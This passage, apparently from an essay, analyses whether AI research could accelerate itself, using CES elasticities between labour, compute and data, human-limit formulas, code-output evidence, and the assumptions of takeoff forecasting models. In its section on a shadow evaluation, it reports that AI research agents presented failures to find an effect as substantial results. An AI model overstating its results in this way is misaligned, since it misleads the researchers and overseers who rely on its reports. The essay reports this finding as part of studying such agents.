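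AI research is more like maths than biology in that, as Chan and colleagues point out, agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. But each test uses compute, so a company that overcomes a data shortage by running such tests may run short of compute instead.

### Will data slow self-improvement?

Davidson expects automated researchers to find learning methods that need much less data. He told Transformer that we know this is possible because people learn from so little. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed vastly more. An AI system that learned efficiently could practise mostly in generated environments, and a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm that its skills carried over to new fields. Davidson also expects companies to spend whatever it takes.

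The comparison with people shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long researchers would take to discover how to achieve it. A teenager also has sixteen years of experience before the first driving lesson, so 20 hours understates the data involved.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. AI research involves skills such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and operating enormous computing clusters. People learn these through experience and often can't write down what they know. Reed imagines that every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wears a camera and explains their work aloud. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings takes months, the first attempt to train on them fails, and researchers need more time to learn how to use this new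 kind of data. Reed thinks such delays could stretch rapid progress out by several years.

Patel also expects models to need enormous numbers of examples of experts at work in every field. Companies already put effort into such examples, and this has made Millidge somewhat more doubtful that human-level AI is close, because a system that could really learn for itself shouldn't need them.

In the CES function, more efficient learning multiplies the value of the data a company has. If the company has no data for an essential skill and the elasticity is below one, output is zero however efficiently it learns. To avoid this result, Davidson has to argue that experience in other fields can substitute for the missing data. Reed disagrees, at least for skills that people learn only by doing the job.

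Reed's example is also harder than what a self-sustaining acceleration requires, because a company can improve its software on existing chips without knowing how to manufacture them. The company would still need the skills of its own researchers, and Chan and colleagues note that AI companies have unmatched data on how their staff work. An automated researcher could use records of past experiments to learn some of the judgement that Reed considers so hard to acquire.

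Data could therefore limit some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that improve AI research from broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where feedback is fast, but lack the data to become equally good at medicine or management. AI research would then accelerate well before most people noticed much change in their own work.

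### No estimate of the elasticity

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between data and research labour. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that economists should treat data as a separate input, but they don't choose a formula. They see signs that data and other inputs are partly substitutes and partly complements, and say that the elasticities "remain empirically undetermined".

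*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reports how much the share of human work that a model can replace rises when its training data grows by one percent. These figures look similar to elasticities of substitution, but they measure how useful data is to a model and don't show whether more researchers could make up for having less data.

The standard formula for training language models offers another clue. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues write a model's prediction error as

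L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no amount of training can remove, and A and B are constants. If the exponents a and b are equal, the error above E depends on a CES combination of model size and data, with ρ = −a and an elasticity of 1/(1 + a). Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the exponent on data, which would put the elasticity between 0.67 and 0.77. Model size and data are therefore complements within a training run. But the formula holds the training method fixed, so it leaves out the contribution of research labour, which is to find better methods.

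Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity between compute and labour from differences in what companies spent on each. Doing the same for data would require several years of figures from multiple companies on how much data they used, what it cost and what they paid their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of spending on data. They suggest outsiders could build partial estimates from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

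Data would be hard to measure even with complete accounts. A token of random web text is worth much less than a token of expert reasoning, and the value of either depends on what the buyer already has. Companies also make data with their own staff and chips, so an accountant could record the same project as data, labour or compute.

An experiment might avoid some of these problems. A company could give automated research teams the same goal and the same compute, and vary the amount of labour and new data separately. If teams with a hundred times the labour achieved little more than teams with ten times the labour until both received new data, labour and data would be complements.

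## Research tasks that only people can do

A company with enough chips and data could still run short of people. Its AI systems might write all the code and run all the experiments but be unable to choose which questions are worth the effort. The pace of research would then depend on how quickly its staff could do the remaining work.

### Research as a set of tasks

Economists usually study this problem with a task model. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the search for new ideas as many tasks, such as finding research materials, analysing data and solving equations. Once machines can do a task, they can completely replace people in that task. But the tasks complement each other, so the model combines them in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution below one.

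The elasticity in this model measures how well one research task can replace another, for example how far extra coding makes up for poorly chosen experiments. It need not equal the σ in earlier sections, which measures how well research labour can replace chips or data.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, because a shortage of any one of them holds back the total. They work out what would happen to the American economy if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

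(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. At an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by less than a fifth if machines became infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the research example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

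Jones and Tonetti also find that machines have contributed most by taking on new tasks. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, but their machines had improved as fast as they really did, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This figure depends on asking ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, their evidence that machines improved faster than people nearly disappears.

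### The human limit

Suppose a company has L researchers, and AI systems can do a share a of its research tasks. The researchers leave those tasks to the AI systems and divide themselves among the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − a) times as many people as before. If the AI systems supply unlimited labour, the terms for the automated tasks in the CES function shrink to zero. The most research the company can do is then

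((1 − a) × (L/(1 − a))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI derives this human limit in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The table shows the limit as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
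| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | about 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | about 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

These limits are much higher than the ceilings for fixed compute, because people can move to other tasks. With 90 percent of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be 10 if the people whose tasks AI had taken over did nothing. Moving them to the remaining tasks puts ten times as many people on each, which raises the limit to 100. Fixed compute doesn't allow a similar increase, because automating the thinking doesn't free any of the chips that run experiments.

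The formula assumes that everyone who moves to the remaining tasks is as good at them as the people already doing them. This may be too optimistic if those tasks require rare judgement. Suppose AI takes over nine tenths of the work, and the staff who did it are only half as good at what remains. The company then has the equivalent of 55 percent of its staff on the remaining tasks, and the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 falls from 100 to 55. If the staff who move can't do those tasks at all, the limit falls to 10.

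The limit rises whenever AI learns to do more tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can produce exponentially growing research effort, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, each halving of the human share of tasks would quadruple the limit.

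A small set of tasks that AI never learns to do would eventually cap research output. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, output could never exceed 72 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3, or 400 times at 0.5. The cap might go unnoticed for a long time. In one set of simulations by Jones and Tonetti, which extends the historical pace of automation, growth is almost the same for the first 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything.

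### Why more capable AI is not enough

The human limit assumes unlimited AI labour, but a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of automated researchers. The next table shows how much research such a company can do at an elasticity of 0.5, again as a multiple of what its staff could do alone.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
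|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, adding AI labour soon stops helping. If a company has ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent achieves nothing, because the company would spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

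Tadepalli therefore distinguishes capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency in this model. Research improves the general level of AI technology, A, through an equation much like Whitfill and Wu's. If A rises by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. In the notation of earlier sections, the returns are

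efficiency returns = λη/(1 − φ)

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)(1 − φ))

A self-sustaining acceleration requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the AI labour that a chip supplies and the human limit. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. A higher σ makes the requirement on the human limit easier to meet, because each newly automated task then raises that limit further.

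### Estimating the two returns

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only summary figures. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon on METR's tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

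To turn time horizons into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli then fits a curve to the times people needed for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

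Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing on fixed hardware. Research labour at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. In continuous growth rates, and with σ at 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI, the calculation is

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

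Here 1.31 measures how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer, 1.93 is the yearly growth of time horizons, 0.39 is 1 − σ, and 0.86 is the yearly growth of research labour. Without rounding, the result is 3.45.

The 1.31 is the number with the least support. It comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest of these took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last for months. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work. METR's tasks are also clearly scoped and automatically scored, unlike much research, so a long time horizon on them may exaggerate what AI can do in a laboratory.

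For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to a study of open-weight models (models anyone can download), which found that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given score on difficult science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year. The rest goes to estimates of how much the compute needed for training has fallen. The combined growth rate is 0.92 a year, and dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The result would be 1.36 using only the study of open-weight models, and about 0.1 using only the lowest estimate, which counts just the improvements that help small and large models equally.

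Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on the ranges and on a model that leaves out important parts of AI research. The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together and only 2 percent for σ alone.

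σ matters little in this calibration because AI takes over tasks so quickly that the human limit rises fast enough even if no task can substitute for another. Setting σ = 0 in the calculation above lowers the capability returns to about 1.35, still above 1. If each doubling of the time horizon automated only 30 percent of the remaining work, σ would matter more, and the capability condition would hold only for σ above about 0.47.

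This result can't settle the dispute over compute, because the model includes chips only for running automated researchers, not for experiments. A company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still be limited by a fixed amount of experimental compute. Counting experimental compute as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do for OpenAI, would also change the estimates. The growth rate of research inputs would rise from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, and the efficiency returns would drop to 0.8. The returns would fall further once compute stopped growing.

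The model also leaves out some ways progress could be faster. In the model, AI never takes over every task, so research without people can't be described. An AI system much better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task, although forecasts of very rapid progress often rely on this ability.

### Eight times as much code

AI has changed coding more than any other research task so far, and records of code output give some evidence on the elasticity between tasks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output.

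Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI hasn't sped up the rest of their work, and that they divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If AI makes coding g times as fast, the uplift is

U = (0.5 × g^(σ − 1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ − 1))

As g grows without limit and σ is below one, this approaches the human limit for 50 percent automation.

Nobody has measured g, the factor by which coding speed has increased, but the growth in total code helps to estimate it. Code output grows by g multiplied by the proportional change in time spent coding. If coding and other work are complements, researchers who code faster spend more of their time on the other work, so coding speed must rise much more than eightfold to produce eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so an increase of less than eightfold is enough.

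| σ between coding and other work | Researcher uplift | Time now spent coding | Speed-up of coding (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | about 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | about 23 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |

The uplift stays close to 2.8 across this range because two effects nearly cancel out. At a low elasticity, a given speedup in coding is worth less, but the eightfold increase in code output implies a larger speedup. This is partly luck, since the effects cancel most closely when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4. The uplift depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding than on σ. At an elasticity of one, it would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30 percent of their time, and 4.3 if it had taken 70 percent.

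The same figures put a lower bound on σ. At an elasticity of zero, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions, so even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. At 0.3, Anthropic's contributors would now spend 3.5 percent of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Kwa thinks they probably spend more than 17 percent and code less than 23 times as fast as before, which would make σ at least 0.5. A record of how they spend their time would give a better estimate. If coding now took 30 percent of it, σ would be about 0.67.

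If the elasticity were 0.5, there would be little more to gain from faster coding alone, because the uplift would already be 2.75 and could not exceed 4.

All of this depends on whether eight times as many lines of code means eight times as much useful code. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, its real output has risen about 4.4-fold. AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa finds that accounting for this lowers the uplift to 2.3–2.7, or to 1.8–2.1 if the code is also wordier.

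Some of the new code may also be worth very little. Kwa reports that colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a map of all the tasks in a project. People might code more because AI makes it fun, and they are poor judges of whether it helps. Open-source developers in METR's 2025 study thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

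Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thinks the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6 at an elasticity of one. Under Kwa's assumption that contributors spend at least 17 percent of their time coding, the lower bound on σ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.4 with a 4.4-fold increase in code, and to about 0.2 with a 2.5-fold increase.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and it could be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding. The evidence against an elasticity near zero is fairly good, because code output has probably more than doubled even after these corrections. But the bound of 0.5 is weak. It also applies only to coding and other work within a researcher's job, so we can't use it to judge how well researchers replace chips.

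### Which tasks AI could not do

How much people limit AI research depends on which tasks still require them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

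One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

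Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They then presented their failures to find an effect as substantial results. Neither spent half of its budget for running the model.

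The agents also had AI reviewers check their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents treated serious and minor flaws alike, and responded mainly by qualifying their claims. The tasks that still needed people were therefore deciding how much evidence to gather for an idea, recognising a dead end, and knowing which criticisms require starting over.

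These are also the skills a company needs to save compute. Davidson's case for a high speed ceiling relies on automated researchers choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments but choose them badly would use up scarce compute faster. If people have to make these choices, having too few people would worsen any compute shortage.

The evidence comes from only two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. According to R&D World, a research and development news site, members of the core team had publicly argued that self-improving AI is unlikely to arrive soon. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, although this agent used its whole budget in a little over two days. The team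 couldn't fully test Anthropic's more powerful Fable 5 because Anthropic restricts its use for advanced AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research questions. Much of the work there is improving a known score, which agents already do well. Companies might also be able to train agents in research judgement by rewarding them when AI reviewers approve of their work. The reviewers' persistent criticism suggests that they can recognise bad research, but the experiment included no good papers, so we can't tell whether they would have recognised good research too.

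## Values borrowed from other industries and the forecasts built on them

Forecasters have often judged how well researchers can replace chips by borrowing estimates from manufacturing, where economists have spent decades measuring how readily machines replace workers.

### How economists measure the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is hard to measure because technology changes at the same time as wages and machine costs. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and factories end up with 10 percent more machinery per worker. The elasticity is one if the change in relative costs caused the whole increase, but 0.5 if half of it came from new kinds of machines that factories would have bought anyway. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data over time on output, inputs and what an extra unit of each input adds can't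 separate these explanations.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines depend on what they assume about technology. Berndt assumed in 1976 that new technology favoured neither workers nor machines, and found an elasticity of one. Antràs, and later Klump, McAdam and Willman, allowed it to favour one or the other and found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

The elasticity of 0.7 that Epoch AI used comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which compared factories with each other. For the final version of the study, Oberfield and Raval (2021) used census records of more than 180,000 American factories a year. They assumed that machines cost the same everywhere in the country. Wages differ between local labour markets, and these differences last for many years. Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity from the difference in machinery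 per worker between factories in high-wage areas and similar factories elsewhere.

At an elasticity of 0.4, a factory that pays 10 percent higher wages uses about 4 percent more machinery per worker. Because wages rise by more than machinery per worker, its spending on machinery falls by about 6 percent relative to its spending on labour. Oberfield and Raval measured this change in relative spending.

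Wages might also be high in some places because the factories there have unusual technology, which would push the estimate towards one. To check, Oberfield and Raval used wage differences that have other causes. For example, people accept lower pay to live somewhere with a pleasant climate, and the climate probably doesn't affect which machines a factory can use. These checks gave elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.6, close to the 0.3 to 0.5 from the simpler comparison.

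This is the elasticity inside a single factory. An industry can also replace workers in another way, because higher wages let factories that rely on machines undercut factories that rely on people, and customers switch to them. In the simplest version of the model, the elasticity for the industry is

σ(industry) = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity inside each factory, and ε (epsilon) measures how readily customers switch between factories. χ (chi) measures how much factories differ in their reliance on machines, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if some use only machines and the rest use only people. Oberfield and Raval found that χ averages about 0.1, so most substitution happens inside factories. If σ is 0.45 and ε is 2.9 (roughly their average after allowing for materials), the industry's elasticity is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.7.

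The 2014 version reported that the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole was about 0.7 and had been stable since 1970. The published version gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, and one set of estimates falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. Forecasters who still use 0.7 are therefore using the top of the revised range. With equal weights, lowering the elasticity from 0.72 to 0.54 would reduce the speed ceiling for AI research from about 5.9 times to 2.3 times.

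Other methods give very different estimates. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated 1.25 by comparing changes in the price of capital across countries, and Piketty estimated 1.3 to 1.6. If either estimate applied to AI research, its speed would have no ceiling.

Combining many studies can still give a biased estimate, because researchers are more likely to publish some results than others. An economist may discard an implausibly low or negative elasticity as a mistake but publish a high one that is just as wrong. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average fell from 0.9 to 0.3 after they corrected for this publication bias and for two problems with the methods. Publication bias accounted for at least half of the drop.

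With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.3 would mean that unlimited research labour could speed up AI research by only about 35 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the sixfold gain that Lifland and Kokotajlo's eight researchers expected from better talent alone. So either the corrected average is a poor guide to AI research, or those researchers were far too optimistic.

Estimates for research itself are more relevant than estimates for factories. Growiec, Mućk and Peter McAdam studied American research as a whole and found that labour and capital, such as laboratory equipment, are complements in it. This is evidence that complementarity isn't limited to factories. But the result covers all kinds of research together, and a chemistry laboratory can't make its equipment more productive by rewriting software, as an AI company can.

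### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Davidson argues in Forethought's note that economic estimates should count for little in AI research. One reason is that the ratio of labour to capital in the data typically varies by a factor of about two, while forecasts of self-improving AI depend on what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold or more. Economists also chose the CES function largely for convenience, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

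Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 is especially hard to extrapolate. They define the elasticity for manufacturing as the response to a small change in wages or the cost of capital, and they deliberately assume no formula for the whole sector. Using 0.7 to calculate a speed ceiling therefore requires assuming that the elasticity stays at 0.7 however far the mix of inputs moves.

Assuming that the elasticity stays constant has a large effect on forecasts. If the elasticity in AI research were 0.71 until research labour had grown tenfold, and one after that, then with equal weights and 100,000 times today's labour, research would go about 34 times as fast as today. If the elasticity stayed at 0.71, research would go only 5.5 times as fast. A dataset in which the ratio of inputs only doubles could not distinguish these cases.

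The error could also go the other way. Growiec and Mućk found that in the American economy, the elasticity tended to be lower when there was less capital per unit of labour. Every forecast about vast numbers of automated researchers has to extrapolate, including Davidson's own, which puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The need to extrapolate is a good reason to consider a wider range of values, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher than the factory estimates.

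### Time to redesign the work

Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and that the Cobb–Douglas function, with its elasticity of one, describes long-run growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested an explanation in 2003. A business that suddenly gets many more workers can't do much with them at first, because its production methods suit the old mix of workers and machines. Over time it invents methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks a company with millions of automated researchers could develop these methods in days or weeks instead of years, because they would think very fast.

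Oberfield and Raval's data support part of this argument. When they followed individual factories over time, the elasticity was about 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. They also modelled how inventors might respond to higher wages by designing machines that save labour. If the short-run elasticity is below one, the long-run elasticity lies between the short-run value and one. In their model, redesign therefore makes a shortage less serious but never turns complements into substitutes.

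The main factory estimates already allow for much of this adjustment, because they come from wage differences that had lasted long enough for factories to change their methods with the technology then available. The evidence for a long-run elasticity of one has also weakened. A Cobb–Douglas economy with competitive markets would pay workers a constant share of income, but workers' share in American manufacturing has fallen by more than 15 percentage points over several decades.

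Fast thinking might not make redesign fast either, because researchers who invent a way to do research with fewer chips still need chips to check that it works. If the new method predicts the results of large training runs from small ones, they have to carry out at least some of the large runs to check the predictions.

However, an AI company could get around the compute shortage by switching projects. Davidson compares the CES function to a chain that is as strong as its weakest link. He argues that if there are several routes to better AI, the strongest link matters instead, because a company needs only one route that isn't short of compute. We can examine this claim with the formula for factories and industries, using research projects in place of factories.

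Suppose half of a company's research budget goes to projects where compute is 75 percent of the cost, such as new methods for training large models. The other half goes to projects where compute is 25 percent of the cost, such as better software around finished models. These shares give a χ of 0.25, more than twice the average in manufacturing. If the elasticity within each project is only 0.4, the company's overall elasticity then depends on ε, which here measures how readily progress from one kind of project replaces progress from the other.

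| How readily one kind of progress replaces the other (ε) | Elasticity for the company |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.05 |

Nobody has measured ε, but Davidson's argument works if it is high, meaning that a company can largely replace new training methods with better software around its models. If the company needs both kinds of progress, moving researchers between projects helps very little.

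Even the elasticity of 1.05 in the last row wouldn't remove the speed ceiling, because it describes only the first small shift in the mix. Every project in the example needs some compute, and labour and compute are complements within each one, so a fixed number of chips would eventually limit them all. A company could avoid the ceiling permanently only if it had useful projects in which labour could replace compute almost without limit.

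### Better researchers instead of more of them

Davidson points out that automated researchers could become smarter and faster, not just more numerous, which also counts against applying elasticities estimated in manufacturing to AI research. Research depends heavily on the quality of thinking, while a washing machine factory would gain much less from cleverer staff, because its production process is already worked out and it has no equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model.

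Factory estimates partly account for skill. Oberfield and Raval measure labour by what a factory pays its workers rather than by headcount, so a worker who produces and earns twice as much counts as two workers. But this treats skill only as more labour, and in AI research better judgement can also save compute.

We can include this in the CES function without changing the elasticity. If better judgement lets a company learn twice as much from each experiment, that has the same effect as doubling its experimental compute, and the speed ceiling doubles too. At an elasticity of 0.71 with equal weights, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 11.3. Adding average researchers only brings research closer to the existing ceiling. The elasticity therefore doesn't determine the size of the gain from intelligence, and a forecaster could accept the value of 0.7 from manufacturing and still predict very fast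 progress.

Factory data can't show how large this gain would be. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 were poor at the judgement needed to achieve it, though later agents may be better.

### Is a borrowed value better than a guess?

All three objections are reasons to doubt the factory estimates, but none supplies a better number. Economists based those estimates on records of many thousands of businesses and weren't trying to support a view about AI. Davidson's preferred range comes from conversations about what trillions of superintelligent researchers might achieve. Although the factory estimates measure substitution in other industries, they can still be more reliable than guesses about AI research, especially when the people guessing already have a view about how fast AI will progress.

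Davidson treats the borrowed values as weak evidence and recommends taking elasticities very close to one as seriously as those in the range that economists have estimated. This seems reasonable, but a forecaster shouldn't average the two, because the ceiling on research speed rises steeply as the elasticity approaches one. A forecast based only on a middle value such as 0.8 would miss both the possibility that research soon stops speeding up and the possibility that compute hardly matters for years.

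### What the forecasting models assume

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to use these relationships to forecast AI progress. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three CES functions, which cover the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and compute, and AI gradually takes over more of the tasks. The model includes hardware research because Davidson wanted to forecast the whole transition to advanced AI, in which the number of chips also grows.

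In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's larger model of the economy, investment pays for compute and research, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation makes the economy grow, and the larger economy can invest more in AI. The model's main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks in the economy is 0.61, and Epoch AI treats 0.83 as the upper end of the plausible range. This elasticity does not measure how readily researchers can replace experimental compute. Tadepalli's 0.61 for tasks within AI research therefore comes from a value for tasks across the whole economy.

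GATE covers two extremes, in which people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave work for good. We can use the formulas for the human limit to compare the effect of this difference with that of the elasticity. The table shows how many times as much the economy's combined human and AI labour could achieve if AI supplied unlimited labour for 90 percent of tasks.

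| What happens to displaced workers | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| They leave work | 37 | about 76,000 |
| They move to the remaining tasks | about 370 | about 760,000 |

Moving workers multiplies the limit by ten, while raising the elasticity to the top of the range multiplies it by about two thousand. But even the lowest figure allows enormous growth. This may help to explain why, in GATE's simulations, tasks that are hard to automate held back the rest of the economy less than Epoch AI had expected. Sceptics of very fast growth often argue that such tasks will prevent it.

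Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and aren't the organisation's own forecasts. It considers the broad patterns more reliable than the numbers. The model leaves out data shortages and treats all algorithmic progress as equally useful at every scale of compute, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and how quickly AI will improve after that. It combines coding labour and experimental compute in a CES function with a median ρ of −0.155. This gives an elasticity of 0.87, so the two inputs are slight complements. Kwa describes this treatment of labour and compute as similar to a Cobb–Douglas function.

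For small changes, an elasticity of 0.87 gives nearly the same results as Cobb–Douglas, where the elasticity is one. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a weight of 0.45 on compute and 0.55 on labour, according to Kwa. With those weights, doubling the speed of research takes about 3.5 times as much research labour at an elasticity of one, and 3.75 times as much at 0.87. The difference becomes large only with vast amounts of labour, because at 0.87 adding labour alone can speed up research by at most about 173 times.

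The elasticity of 0.87 comes from the forecasters' judgments of how research would change in extreme cases, such as unlimited coding labour, rather than from factory data. Their 90 percent range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times normal. If the inputs have equal weights, those ceilings would correspond to elasticities from 0.5 to 0.88, nearly the whole range that Davidson reports for economic estimates. Asking about AI research directly has therefore not produced a more precise estimate than borrowing from other industries.

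The model accounts for researcher quality separately, by multiplying the output of the CES function by "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as a median one. Because taste is outside the CES function, better taste can keep speeding up research even after extra coding labour has stopped helping.

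This choice largely determines what the model predicts after full automation. The AI Futures Project finds that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating in 38 percent of its simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 percent longer than the one before. These results assume that coding labour and compute stay fixed, so the elasticity between them does not affect whether taste alone is enough.

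Lifland also adjusts the model's results by hand. The model gives a 43 percent chance that AI will go from automating coding to far surpassing people at nearly everything within three years, and Lifland raises this to 60 percent. The main reason is that AI might also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. Another is that companies with huge amounts of research labour could move to projects that need less compute, a possibility the model leaves out. In 2026 the group added the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast progress less likely.

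Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of one. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the opposite extreme and leave labour out of their main model. Algorithmic progress in that model depends only on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas are to find, which they acknowledge rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. This omission has some justification, because at any elasticity below one, research effort becomes almost proportional to compute once labour is plentiful enough. Their model therefore describes a company that has already reached its speed ceiling.

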